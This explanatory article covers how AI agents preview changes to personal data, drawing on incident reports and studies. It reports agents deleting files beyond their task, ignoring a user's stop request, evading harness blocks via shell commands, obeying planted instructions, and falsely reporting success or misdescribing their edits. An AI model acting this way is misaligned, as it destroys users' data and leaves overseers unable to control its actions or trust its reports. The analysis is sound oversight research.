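# Previewing AI-proposed changes to personal data before they are applied: what adequate disclosure requires

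## What happens between an AI agent's proposal and a change to your data?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in software, such as moving appointments in a calendar, rather than only writing answers. Many agents ask the user for approval before taking such an action. A preview is whatever the user sees about a change before it takes lasting effect, whether that is a one-sentence description or a full list of old and new values. If the preview leaves out an important part of the change, the user approves that part without seeing it.

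Personal data here means the information people keep about their own lives and the people they know: contacts, calendars, mail, photos, documents, and health and financial records. It also includes an assistant's stored memory, the notes it keeps about its user between conversations. *How tool use works*, a developers' guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lists a tool for managing memory alongside tools for editing files and operating a browser, so an edit to those notes can take the same route as an edit to a document.

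Software keeps much of this data as records. A record is one stored item, such as a contact, and a field is one entry in it, such as a phone number. Google's *REST Resource* page for contacts lists more than thirty fields for a single person, and the name field has a separate part for a suffix such as "Jr."

An agent can create a record, which at worst adds clutter, or overwrite a field, which erases the old value. It can also merge two records into one, delete a record, or move it somewhere else. Moving a file can replace another file that already has the same name at the destination. An agent can also share a record with someone. Sharing doesn't alter the record itself, but it is the hardest of these changes to undo because the recipient will still know what they have read.

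### An address book with 1,200 contacts

Suppose a user has 1,200 contacts collected from several phones and mail accounts, and many people appear twice. The user tells an agent to merge the duplicates, and the agent proposes 150 merges of two records each. If all the merges are applied, 1,050 contacts remain.

Two of the merges are bad. One combines the records of a father and son who share a name. The other combines two records for the same friend but loses an allergy note that was in one of them.

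### From the instruction to the tool call

The language model inside an agent only produces text. As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." A program called the harness carries out the model's actions and can stop to ask the user. The harness sends the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to a program, such as "update contact 481 with these values". The harness runs the call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. This loop continues until the model gives a final answer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, notes that a session may include hundreds of these rounds.

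For the address book, the model's first calls only read the contacts. The model then decides which records look like the same person and which values to keep. The user may or may not see this plan. The contacts don't change until later calls write to the address book.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to outside programs. Each tool comes with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs, all supplied by its developer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, notes that no central authority verifies that the names and descriptions fully cover what the tools do. The rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also require client programs to treat a developer's notes on a tool's behavior as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.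 So when an approval request names a tool, the user is reading the developer's label, which may leave out some of what the tool does.

### Where the harness can stop

The harness controls what happens between the model's request and its execution. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists steps that can go there, including permission checks, policy rules, validation of the proposed inputs, and human approval. Anthropic's software kit for building agents first applies rules that forbid or allow certain calls, and only calls that those rules leave open reach the user. According to Anthropic, execution then stays paused until the user answers, however long that takes.

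Systems differ in what they show the user. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a harness for personal agents that sends the user the tool's name, the proposed values and the agent's reason for the call. When the agent lacks information, it can send the user questions through the same channel. An approval request stops the agent to get authorization, while a question of this kind stops it to get a fact that only the user has. For the father and son, "Are these two the same man?" is a much more useful question than "May I run this update?" Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool can also reply to a call by requesting more input before it finishes.

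A developer can offer the user more than a yes-or-no choice. Anthropic's kit supports approval with changes, so a user could add the missing note before the update runs. It also supports rejection with a reason, which the model receives and can act on.

The Model Context Protocol requires none of this. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that programs show users a tool's inputs before sending them, but it leaves the design of the interface open. Its stated reason for showing the inputs is to prevent data leaks, which is a separate problem from bad edits to data that stays where it is.

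An automated check, rather than a person, may decide whether a proposed change goes ahead. An October 22 update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces this as the new default for most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The check reviews each action in place of the user, allowing those it judges safe and blocking those it judges risky.

### The write, and the copies

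Once the harness lets a call through, it reaches the program that holds the data. Google's contacts interface has methods for creating, updating and deleting contacts, but none for merging them. To merge two contacts, an agent using this interface has to make two writes, first overwriting one record with the combined values and then deleting the other, so the 150 merges become 300 writes.

The way an update overwrites a record determines which data survives. According to Google's *Method* page for updating a contact, the caller names the fields to change, and the new values replace everything in those fields. An update that names the phone number field but lists only the new number therefore deletes the existing ones. Some fields can hold only one entry, including the name, the birthday and the "biography", where Google Contacts keeps the user's note. A merged record for the father and son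 can therefore carry both men's phone numbers but only one birthday. If the son's record had "Jr." in the name, the merged record either loses the suffix or applies it to his father too.

The allergy note is even easier to lose. If both of the friend's records have notes, the agent has to combine them. If only the record marked for deletion has a note, the agent has to copy it to the other record first. If the agent doesn't do this, the update contains only the values it chose to keep, and the deletion contains only a record's identifier. A user who reads every input to both calls, as the protocol recommends, will not find the word "allergy", because it was in the old record, which was never on the screen. To see the loss, the user needs both the state before the change and the proposed state. A diff is a list, computed by a program, of exactly what differs between the two.

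Google's interface rejects an update if the contact has changed since the agent last read it, so the agent can't unknowingly overwrite an edit the user made in the meantime. But this check only tests whether the agent's copy is current, so a bad merge based on current data still passes.

The change then spreads to phones and other programs, which keep their own copies of the address book and periodically check the server for updates. Google's *Read and Manage Contacts* shows that these updates include deleted contacts, marked as such so that the program can handle them accordingly. According to Google's reference text, as reproduced on cljdoc, a write may take several minutes to appear in these updates. The user with the address book therefore has a short and unreliable interval before the deletion of the allergy note reaches their phone.

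Some of these changes can be reversed. According to Google's *Edit or delete contacts*, Google Contacts keeps deleted contacts in a trash folder for 30 days and lets users undo changes in bulk over the same period. Its built-in duplicate finder, which has a "Merge" button for single suggestions and a "Merge all" button for all of them, also lets users separate contacts after merging them. Undo is useful, but only if the user notices the mistake in time. A user will probably discover that a father's and son's contacts were merged when the father answers a call meant for his son, but nothing will alert them to a missing note.

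### Three places for a preview

The user's first chance to check the changes is when the agent presents a plan, before the work starts. For the address book, the plan might be to match contacts by full name, keep the newer record and copy over any missing phone numbers. A careful user could catch both errors here. Matching by full name would merge a father's record with that of a son who has the same name, and copying over only phone numbers would lose any notes in the older record. But the user would have to infer this from the general rules, without seeing any of the records to be merged.

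Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic thinks that many users approve single requests by reflex, but also that most of those requests are for safe, routine commands, in which case there is less to reject. Users may also reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way. The difference in rejection rates is therefore not enough to conclude that plans are the better preview.

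An approval prompt comes later, when a particular tool call is waiting to run, so it can show the specific record and values involved. But the address book cleanup requires 300 writes. If the agent sends them one at a time and the harness asks about each, the user's attention declines long before the last prompt, an effect known as approval fatigue. Google also accepts updates and deletions in batches, so the agent could instead send all 150 updates in one call and all 150 deletions in another. The user would then answer only two prompts, but the two bad merges would be hard to spot in such long lists. Because each merge is split between two calls, the user may also have to decide on the update before the agent has requested the deletion, and so without seeing the whole merge.

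The remaining place for a preview is after the agent has done the work but before the changes become permanent. In this technique, called staging, the agent makes its changes in a separate copy or layer, and the user later commits or discards them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that does this. The agent edits files as usual and sees its own edits, while the real files stay unchanged. At the end, the user gets a list of files added, modified, deleted or renamed, and can commit the changes, abort them or leave them for later. The agent cannot commit its own work. Their argument for the design is that any review comes too late to prevent damage if the agent writes directly to the real files.

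In principle, staging suits the address book well. The user could compare each of the 150 finished merged records with the two it came from before any phone received a copy. However, the methods Google lists for contacts write directly to the address book, so the harness would have to store the staged records itself. Staging the address book also can't hold back what the agent does elsewhere, such as emailing a contact halfway through to ask which number is current.

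### Permission and preview

Before seeing any of these previews, the user has usually already given the agent access to their account. Google words the permission for contacts as "See, edit, download, and permanently delete your contacts" and the one for mail as "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email from Gmail". Agreeing once to the contacts permission allows the agent to make any edit to any contact, but the user can't judge at that point whether a particular edit is right, because none has been proposed yet.

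Permissions can be much finer than this. Yan tested a scheme in which people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for kinds of consequence, such as spending money, deleting something or accessing private information. Yan also separates these preferences from what the task called for. Booking an airport ride the user requested is part of the task, even if the user wants the agent to ask before paying. Reading the user's bank transactions without being asked, to help with a travel budget, goes beyond the task and is called overreach.

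In the address book, an agent that also deleted forty people the user hadn't called in years would be overreaching, even though Google's grant permits it. Merging the father's and son's records is a different kind of failure. The agent had permission to edit both records, and the user wanted duplicates merged, but these records belong to different people. A rule against merging would prevent the mistake, but it would also prevent the agent from doing the job. If the agent has to ask first, the user sees the proposed merge, but whether they catch the mistake depends on what the prompt shows.

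Products often put both questions in the same dialog. In Letta, a platform for building agents, an approval request can include permissions for the user to grant and diffs of the proposed file changes. Both are optional, so a request can include the permissions without the diffs. Anthropic's kit has an option to approve and remember, which runs the waiting call and stores a rule that lets later matching calls skip the prompt. A user might check the first contact update closely, find nothing wrong and choose that option to save time. If the stored rule matches every contact update, the other 149 run without a prompt.

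## What harm have unseen changes done, and would a preview have caught it?

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of file misuse dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They developed a set of labels by reading 100 reports themselves, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

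Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a flaw with no demonstrated impact. The study's damage figures cover the first two groups (207 reports), and each figure leaves out reports that lack the relevant detail.

### What the agents did to the files

Agents overwrote files in 44% of these reports, for example by replacing working code with placeholders or by cutting a file down to zero bytes. They deleted files in 39%, in some cases a whole drive. In 17% they leaked secrets such as access keys. A preview that lists only file names wouldn't reveal overwriting, the most common of the three, because an overwritten file keeps its name and location. Similarly, a merged contact still looks like a contact after losing its allergy note.

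In 68% of the reports that record the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. In another 21%, the agent recognized the harm and apologized, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as made-up test results or recovery steps. An agent that doesn't notice a deletion afterward probably wouldn't have mentioned it in a description written beforehand.

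Users did better. Among the reports that record whether they noticed the harm, 83% say they noticed immediately, 10% say they noticed later, and 8% say they never did. This is somewhat encouraging for previews, since people who recognize damage on sight might also recognize it in a list of proposed changes. But 83% is probably too high for agents in general, because people can't report a loss they haven't noticed. The cases in which the user never noticed typically involve stolen credentials and reached the study through security researchers, and nobody looks for losses such as missing allergy notes in the same way.

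Users could not fully recover their data in 40% of the reports that give an outcome (total loss in 23%, partial loss in 17%). Recovery was easy in 31% and took substantial effort in 29%.

These are percentages of public complaints, which are not a random sample of what agents do. Someone who loses a whole drive is more likely to post about it than someone whose agent changed one phone number. So the study can't show how often agents cause harm, or which product is safest. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and Cursor, another programming agent, for 37. But Claude Code may have more users, or users who are more likely to complain on GitHub.

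The reports also mainly involve coding agents, which can run almost any command on a computer. An agent that works through Google's contacts interface has far fewer ways to go wrong. But programmers often keep earlier versions of their files, and few people do that for their address book or photos.

### Why it happened

The model was a cause in 168 of the 290 reports. The counts below overlap because one report can have several causes.

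| Cause in the model | Reports | Example from Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | The user asked the agent to archive files, and it deleted them. |
| Wrong scope | 50 | The user asked the agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. |
| Misused tool | 27 | The agent tried to delete a file named "~". That character also stands for the user's home directory, the folder with all their files, and the agent deleted that instead. |
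| Ignored instruction | 38 | The agent acknowledged a rule and then didn't follow it. |
| Lost instruction | 28 | The user's instruction dropped out of the model's input when the harness shortened a long session. |
| Planted instruction | 21 | The agent obeyed text that an attacker had hidden in a file or a web page. |

A list of the resulting changes would expose the errors in the first three rows fairly well. A user who asked for an archive and sees "deleted" can spot the error without understanding the command. The error with the father and son in the address book is harder to catch. The agent has the right goal and uses the right tool, so the form of the change looks normal. To notice the error, the user has to see the two birthdays side by side or remember that there are two men.

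Failures in the harness contributed to even more reports, 218. In 77 of them, the agent got around a restriction by using a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer's operating system. For example, a harness may block its own delete tool but still let the agent run the system's delete command. In 52 reports, the harness checked the wording of commands but not what they would do to the files.

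User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the approval prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that script to run. Better prompts might have helped in those 31 cases. They could not have helped users who had turned prompts off, but those users could still have reviewed the finished work, as the paper's own file system allows.

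### Harm that a preview of the result would have exposed

In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. In a public post reproduced in PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), he wrote, "Claude deleted a year of con law lecture notes and my current syllabus."

Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the fullest account of what the agent did and said. Claude found one wrong page reference but, instead of correcting it, deleted a file named "Fall 2026 FINAL syllabus .doc" and all the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder. It told Baude before he had noticed, and asked whether he could restore the files through Dropbox or wanted it to try.

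A very simple preview would have been enough here. Updating page numbers shouldn't delete any files, so if Baude had seen a single line with the word "deleted" and the name of the current syllabus, he would have known something was wrong without opening a document or comparing any text. A preview that showed only edits to the old notes would not have revealed the damage, because there were no such edits.

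It isn't clear whether the product would have shown Baude that line. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that neither the model nor the interface Baude used is public. The files disappeared while he was away, so either the session ran without asking him or he had already given a permission that covered the deletion. Anthropic had made its automated check the default two weeks earlier, but nothing published connects that change to this case.

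The second case needed a much more careful preview. In September 2026, according to Cross, a developer told Claude Code to modify only a test copy of some files and not to touch the original. The agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 of the real project files in 103 seconds and also wiped the project's local history in Git, a program that records earlier versions of files. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) takes its title from the agent's apology. Nobody has independently verified the developer's account.

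Cross attributes the deletion to a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes a folder stored in one place also appear in another. The pseudonymous commentator claudenews (2026) suggests in *When an AI agent gets filesystem access* that the agent followed such junctions into the live data while deleting the test environment. This account is weak evidence, but it describes a known hazard and shows how a complete preview can still mislead.

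If that is what happened, the command may have named only the test folder, and a prompt showing the command would have looked right. A list of every file might have looked right too, because a file reached through a junction appears under the test folder's name. The number of files might not have helped either, since a full copy of a project has as many files as the original. To reveal the problem, the preview would have had to show each file's real location or compare the original folder before and after the deletion. The developer had ruled out any change to the original, so any difference would have been a warning.

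Claude Code would probably not have shown any of this. Zhong and colleagues found that approval prompts show commands, but the harm in this case came from where the command led. Watching the agent work would not have been a substitute for a preview, because it was deleting more than 460 files a second.

Two other losses from the summer of 2026 also arose from the difference between a folder's label and its location. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a "variable collision". A variable is a name that stands for a value, such as a folder's address, which the computer fills in when the command runs. A user who sees only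 the name can't tell which folder will be deleted. Seeing the folder's full address and size would have given both developers a good chance of noticing the mistake.

### Harm that only an enforced stop would have prevented

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

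A good preview here would have shown her the sender, subject and date of each message, and the total number. She had already asked for a preview, but didn't get one because she had left it to the agent to provide. Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit, and that the user may step in too late once an agent is running by itself.

Yan doesn't give a cause. The study of 290 reports suggests two possibilities, that the model ignored an instruction or that the instruction dropped out of a long session. A better model might fix the first problem, but Zhong and colleagues point out that it wouldn't fix the second, because the model would no longer have the instruction. A harness that holds every delete call until the user answers works in both cases, because it doesn't rely on the model to keep or follow the instruction. The user also needs a way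 to halt the program itself, because the agent may not follow a message asking it to stop.

The same applies to the address book. If the user only tells the model "Show me each merge before you do it", the agent could comply for the first twenty merges and then apply the other 130 without asking. A harness rule requiring approval for every contact update would cover all 150.

Leaks also require a stop, but for a different reason. When an agent reads a password and sends it to someone, the file containing the password doesn't change, so comparing the files before and after doesn't reveal the leak. Leaks make up 17% of the damage in the study, so such a comparison could have exposed at most 83% of it.

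The real share would have been lower than the estimate. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, including system files in 15% and the user's other files in 14%. A preview limited to the project folder would have left those changes out. The estimate also assumes that the user reads and understands the preview.

### Where backups did the work

A preview might have prevented the deletion of Baude's notes, but he lost nothing because he restored every file through Dropbox. Cross concludes that a backup has to be out of the agent's reach, and the other cases support this. The developer with the 48,000 files had a version history, but it was on the same computer, and the agent reportedly deleted it too. Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, and Zhong and colleagues note that an agent can delete or overwrite that folder like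 any other. Cross also mentions an agent running in Cursor that reportedly deleted PocketOS's live data and backups after it came across a digital key while fixing a test environment.

A backup has to be recent as well as separate. In some of the study's partial losses, users lost work they hadn't yet saved to Git.

Restoring even a good backup undoes the agent's correct changes along with its mistakes. If the user with 1,200 contacts restores last week's address book, the father and son have separate entries again and the allergy note comes back. But the user also loses the other 148 merges and any phone numbers added since. To repair only the two bad merges, the user needs a record of what each merge changed so they can find those two.

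## How does a summary of a change differ from the change itself?

A harness can show a proposed change at four levels of detail: the stated intention ("tidy your contacts"), a summary in words ("merged 150 duplicates"), the tool call itself, and the diff. Users can object only to what they see, so the level determines which mistakes they have a chance of catching. To find the two bad merges among the 150, a user needs enough detail to tell them from the other 148.

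### One merge at four levels

Suppose the father, Martin Keller, is contact 481, with the phone number 555-0142 and a birthday in 1951. His son, Martin Keller Jr., is contact 902, with the number 555-0187, a birthday in 1983 and an email address. The agent treats the two contacts as the same person, copies the email address to contact 481 and deletes contact 902.

| Level | What the user would read | What it leaves out |
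|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | Tidy your contacts. | Which contacts will change, and how |
| Summary | Merged 150 duplicates, including two entries for Martin Keller. | The values in both entries |
| Tool call | Update contact 481: email mkeller@example.com. Delete contact 902. | Everything in contact 902 except the email address |
| Diff | Contact 481: email mkeller@example.com added. Contact 902 deleted: name Martin Keller Jr., phone 555-0187, birthday June 19, 1983, email mkeller@example.com. | The reason for the merge, and any effects outside the two records |

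Only the diff shows the son's phone number. The intention would read the same for any cleanup, and the summary would read the same if the agent had kept the number. The tool call omits the number because, as with the allergy note, it contains only what the agent sends.

Calendar tools can have the same gap. In *EmailBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents that handle office mail, the tool for updating a calendar entry takes an identifier and the changes to make, while the tool for deleting an entry takes only the identifier. A confirmation prompt that repeated the deletion call word for word would not show the user which appointment would be deleted.

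Even a diff can omit the phone number if it covers too little. A comparison of contact 481 before and after the change shows one new email address and no losses. A list of affected records shows that contact 902 is gone, as expected after a merge. The number appears only if the diff covers both records and lists the deleted record's fields. Even then, the user has to work out from the two birthdays, which are 32 years apart, that the contacts are different men.

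Someone reviewing a diff still needs to know what the change was meant to do. William Baude had asked for new page numbers, so the deletion of his syllabus was obviously wrong. In a diff with no stated goal, the deletion could have looked like a cleanup he had requested.

### Exact text that is hard to read

A tool call can be exact and still give the user very little information. Zhong and colleagues describe a request to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file. Codex asked for permission to run a shell script. The script was set to stop on errors, and it checked that the file existed before making the replacement in the compact notation of an editing program named sed. It then searched the file for both words, with an instruction to continue if the search found nothing. The only effect was to change the file's contents from "hello" and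 "world" to "replaced" and "world".

A user who can't read shell scripts would have to trust that this sed command was right, but could quickly judge the text before and after the change. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about similar commands, which would have let later replacements run without a prompt, whatever words they replaced.

### How often agents misdescribe their changes

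The evidence on how AI agents describe their changes comes mainly from programming. A coding agent often submits its work as a pull request, a proposed code change with a description, which the project's maintainers can accept or reject. GitHub keeps the description with the code change, so researchers can compare the two.

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests by five agents with the code. It rated 406 of the descriptions (1.7%) as seriously inconsistent. The share was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor, 0.9% for Claude Code, 0.8% for Codex and 0.4% for Devin. Codex wrote 72% of the pull requests, so the overall figure mainly reflects one agent. Claude Code's share is based on two inconsistent descriptions in only 220 pull requests, too small a sample to rank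 it.

Descriptions were inconsistent most often in tidying jobs, at 4.0% of routine chores and 3.5% of refactoring tasks, which reorganize code without changing what it does. The rate for documentation and tests was 1.0%. Of the task types in the study, tidying jobs are the most like an address book cleanup.

Two annotators sorted 432 descriptions by type of error, including some that were only partly wrong. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes that the code did not contain. In 22.0%, it understated the scope by leaving out significant changes. Another 18.8% were incomplete or placeholder text. Claiming changes that weren't there made up 74.0% of Copilot's errors, while Cursor, Devin and Codex most often understated the scope.

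The most common error, claiming a change that was never made, is probably less dangerous for personal data than understating a change's scope. A falsely claimed merge leaves the user with a duplicate, but an understated summary leads the user to approve a change they don't know about, such as the loss of the allergy note.

The 1.7% depends heavily on how Gong and colleagues measured inconsistency. They gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

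score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file-type part checks, for example, whether test files changed when the description mentions tests. The task-type part checks whether the wording fits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counted as seriously inconsistent. The formula does not test whether any particular sentence is true.

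Two of the researchers checked the method against 600 pull requests that they had labeled by hand. About 74% of the descriptions it flagged were inconsistent, and it found only 55% of all the inconsistent descriptions. If those rates held for the full set, the true share of inconsistent descriptions would be about 2.4%. This estimate is rough because the 600 were not a simple random sample. The researchers also used these labels to choose the 0.61 threshold, which they acknowledge makes the overall percentage less reliable.

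Gong and colleagues also counted partly accurate descriptions as consistent when they calculated the 1.7% figure. A description that covered nine of ten changes could easily pass, so the figure doesn't show how often an agent omits a single change.

Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with seriously inconsistent descriptions and 80.0% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the size of the change, the type of task and the agent. Reviewers may have noticed the mismatch, or poor descriptions may tend to come with poor code. Some of the pull requests may also have been unfinished drafts. Maintainers accepted only 8 of Copilot's 234 inconsistent pull requests, and the paper advises reviewers to look out for empty diffs and work-in-progress labels.

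### Studies that found descriptions and changes well matched

Two other studies used the same public collection of pull requests and had more favorable results. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 accepted pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. It measured how similar each description was to its diff, using AI models that represent a text's meaning as numbers. With one model, the median similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people. Agents scored slightly higher on all four measures in the study.

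Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, assessed descriptions of small and large changes separately. A pull request can contain several commits, each a saved batch of edits with its own message. Agents described single commits better than people did, with a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68, but summarized whole pull requests slightly worse, at 0.86 against 0.88. The pull request scores measure how closely the description matches the commit messages, so an error in a message can carry over into the description without lowering the score.

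In the address book, a line for each merge would correspond to a commit message, and "merged 150 duplicates" would correspond to the pull request description. The results suggest that an agent would write the individual lines better than the overall summary, but a gap of 0.02 is too small to support a firm conclusion.

These studies are good evidence that agents usually write about the right subject, but much weaker evidence that their descriptions are accurate. Similarity scores measure closeness of meaning, and a false sentence can be close to a true one. For example, "kept the son's phone number" and "removed the son's phone number" differ by one word. Gong and colleagues tested a similar kind of model on their labeled sample, and only 8% of the descriptions it flagged were inconsistent. Ogenrwot and Businge also left out rejected pull requests, which removes many of the worst descriptions.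 Maintainers had accepted only 115 of the 406 pull requests that Gong's team flagged.

Studies that check individual statements find many more errors. *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu et al., 2025) reports that about 20% of commit messages written by language models contained hallucinations, or made-up content. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports that coding agents had given their users with logs of what the agents did, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

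The gap between 1.7% and 37% comes largely from what the researchers counted. Yang and colleagues count any report with even one bad sentence, while the other score reflects only a poor overall match. The reports in their sample also cover more than edits, including test results and explanations of what caused a fault, so an agent can list its edits correctly and still be wrong that they solved the problem.

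In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved and another 13% misreported something in the agent's own records. In one of those record errors, an agent added four items to a list of six and reported that the list had grown to 14. The four items were real and correctly saved, and only the total was wrong. A user could catch that error by adding four to six, but couldn't check "merged 150 duplicates" with the same kind of arithmetic.

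A preview is also difficult because the agent must describe a change that hasn't happened yet. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) found that coding agents were wrong in 5.5% of their claims about what the task required and 14.7% of their claims about what their own changes would do. So an agent may restate the user's goal correctly and still be wrong about the effect of its next step.

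### Claims that the work is finished

The shortest summary an agent can give is "done". In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable that summary is on 361 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Their agent was strong, with a mean score of 82.9 against a human reference of 72.4. It completed 290 tasks in full and failed 71. The agent could declare failure but never did, and 64 of the 71 failed runs ended with a claim of success. In 61 of those, it mentioned no obstacle. Of the other seven failed runs, six reached the step limit and one was stopped by a content filter.

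In one failed run, the agent wrote in its reasoning, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible." It then declared the task done. The researchers found no evidence of strategic deception, but the final message would still mislead a user who saw nothing else.

The agent's claims of success were correct 267 times out of 331 (81%), but this accuracy comes from its skill at the tasks, not from its reporting. It claimed success in 92% of the runs that succeeded and 90% of those that failed, so the claim gave the user almost no information about whether a run had succeeded.

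*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) provides the evidence closest to personal data. One of its two test sets, AppWorld, simulates apps for mail, calendars, payments, music and shopping. The agent recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs in which it recorded a verdict on its own work. Typically it had read a lot of data and then declared success without changing anything. Those agents used models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better.

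The second test set simulates customer service and uses newer models. False claims of success made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 48% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. This difference would strongly support independent checks if the telecom tasks were otherwise similar. Advani treats the effect of these checks as a hypothesis because only one setting had them.

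Coding agents also misreport their work to real users. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported the status of its work. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of correction and objection episodes fell, so the trend doesn't show that agents were misreporting more often. The count also leaves out false reports that developers believed.

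All these figures come from code, desktop tasks and simulated services, and none of the studies measured how well agents describe edits to a real address book. A contact merge is simpler than most software changes, so summaries of it may be more accurate. But programmers run tests that can expose a false report, and there are no such tests for an address book.

### Why people still need summaries

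Harnesses should keep summaries rather than show only diffs. If each contact has eight filled fields, the 300 original records contain 2,400 values, and few people would read a list that long closely enough to notice one missing note. A summary can also provide information that a diff can't, such as the agent's reason for thinking that two records belong together. Most summaries are also roughly right. Yang and colleagues applied a strict standard and still identified no false or unsupported claims in 63% of the reports.

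An accurate summary can still leave out part of the change. If the agent writes "I kept both phone numbers", the user can open the record and check. If it writes "merged two entries for Martin Keller", the sentence is true whether or not the merge kept the second number, and it gives the user no reason to check.

People leave things out of their summaries too. *Silent Revision* (2026) compared successive versions of AI developers' safety policies with the developers' own accounts of what had changed. The accounts omitted 118 of 392 material changes and covered another 134 only in part. For one revision of its policy, Anthropic published both a marked-up copy and a written list of changes. The marked-up copy showed all five material changes, but the list left out two, and readers could not have known this from the list alone.

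Even a complete and accurate summary is of little use if it arrives after the action. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked an assistant to email his building manager about a move. The manager replied and asked the assistant to email the moving company, which the user had never requested. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 Flash each sent the email in all three of their runs. Claude told the user exactly what it had done and added that it couldn't confirm that this was his moving company. That doubt would have been a good reason to ask him before sending the email.

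### Who writes the text

The agent that proposes a change is a poor source of information about mistakes in it. If the agent wrongly treats the two Kellers as one man, it will merge their entries and describe the merge as the removal of a duplicate, because the same error produces both the change and the description. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the data, the agent may follow it in the summary as well as in the action. A program that compares stored values can report that 555-0187 is in the address book now and will not be there after the change, without having to determine who Martin Keller is.

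The agent may also not know what its command did. Zhong and colleagues ran agents on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, using their staging file system, YoloFS. After each command, YoloFS showed the agent a computed list of the files that had changed. In 8 of the 11 tasks, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, and it left them for the user to review. With the list, the agent could see what had changed but could still misjudge whether the change was right. Such a list would probably not protect the Kellers, because the agent would see exactly the merge it had intended.

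Another option is to have a second AI model check the agent's summary. The older models that Advani tested were poor at this. On the customer service tasks, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, apparently because they mistook confident wording for success. Yang and colleagues got much better results by using GPT-6 Astra to build a checker that compares each claim with the agent's logs. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it caught 60%.

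A checker that starts from the claims in a summary will not find what the summary leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) identifies this weakness in AI models that review clinical notes. One such reviewer, already in use, had explicit instructions not to flag information that was in the conversation but missing from the note. Yang and colleagues also warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims will give them a reason to leave more out.

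A program can write both diffs and summaries. For the address book, it could count the values that exist before the merges but nowhere afterward, and report something like "150 merges, 2 of which lose information: Martin Keller (phone number, birthday, name suffix) and Ana Costa (note)". That is nearly as short as the agent's version, and it identifies the two bad merges. Real duplicates would make the list longer, because many contain old phone numbers that the agent is right to drop.

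Program-written text also has gaps. If the developer forgot to include notes in the comparison, the program will miss every lost note. Because this happens every time, the developer can find the gap with a test and fix it for everyone. An agent, by contrast, may mention a lost note in one merge and leave it out of the next.

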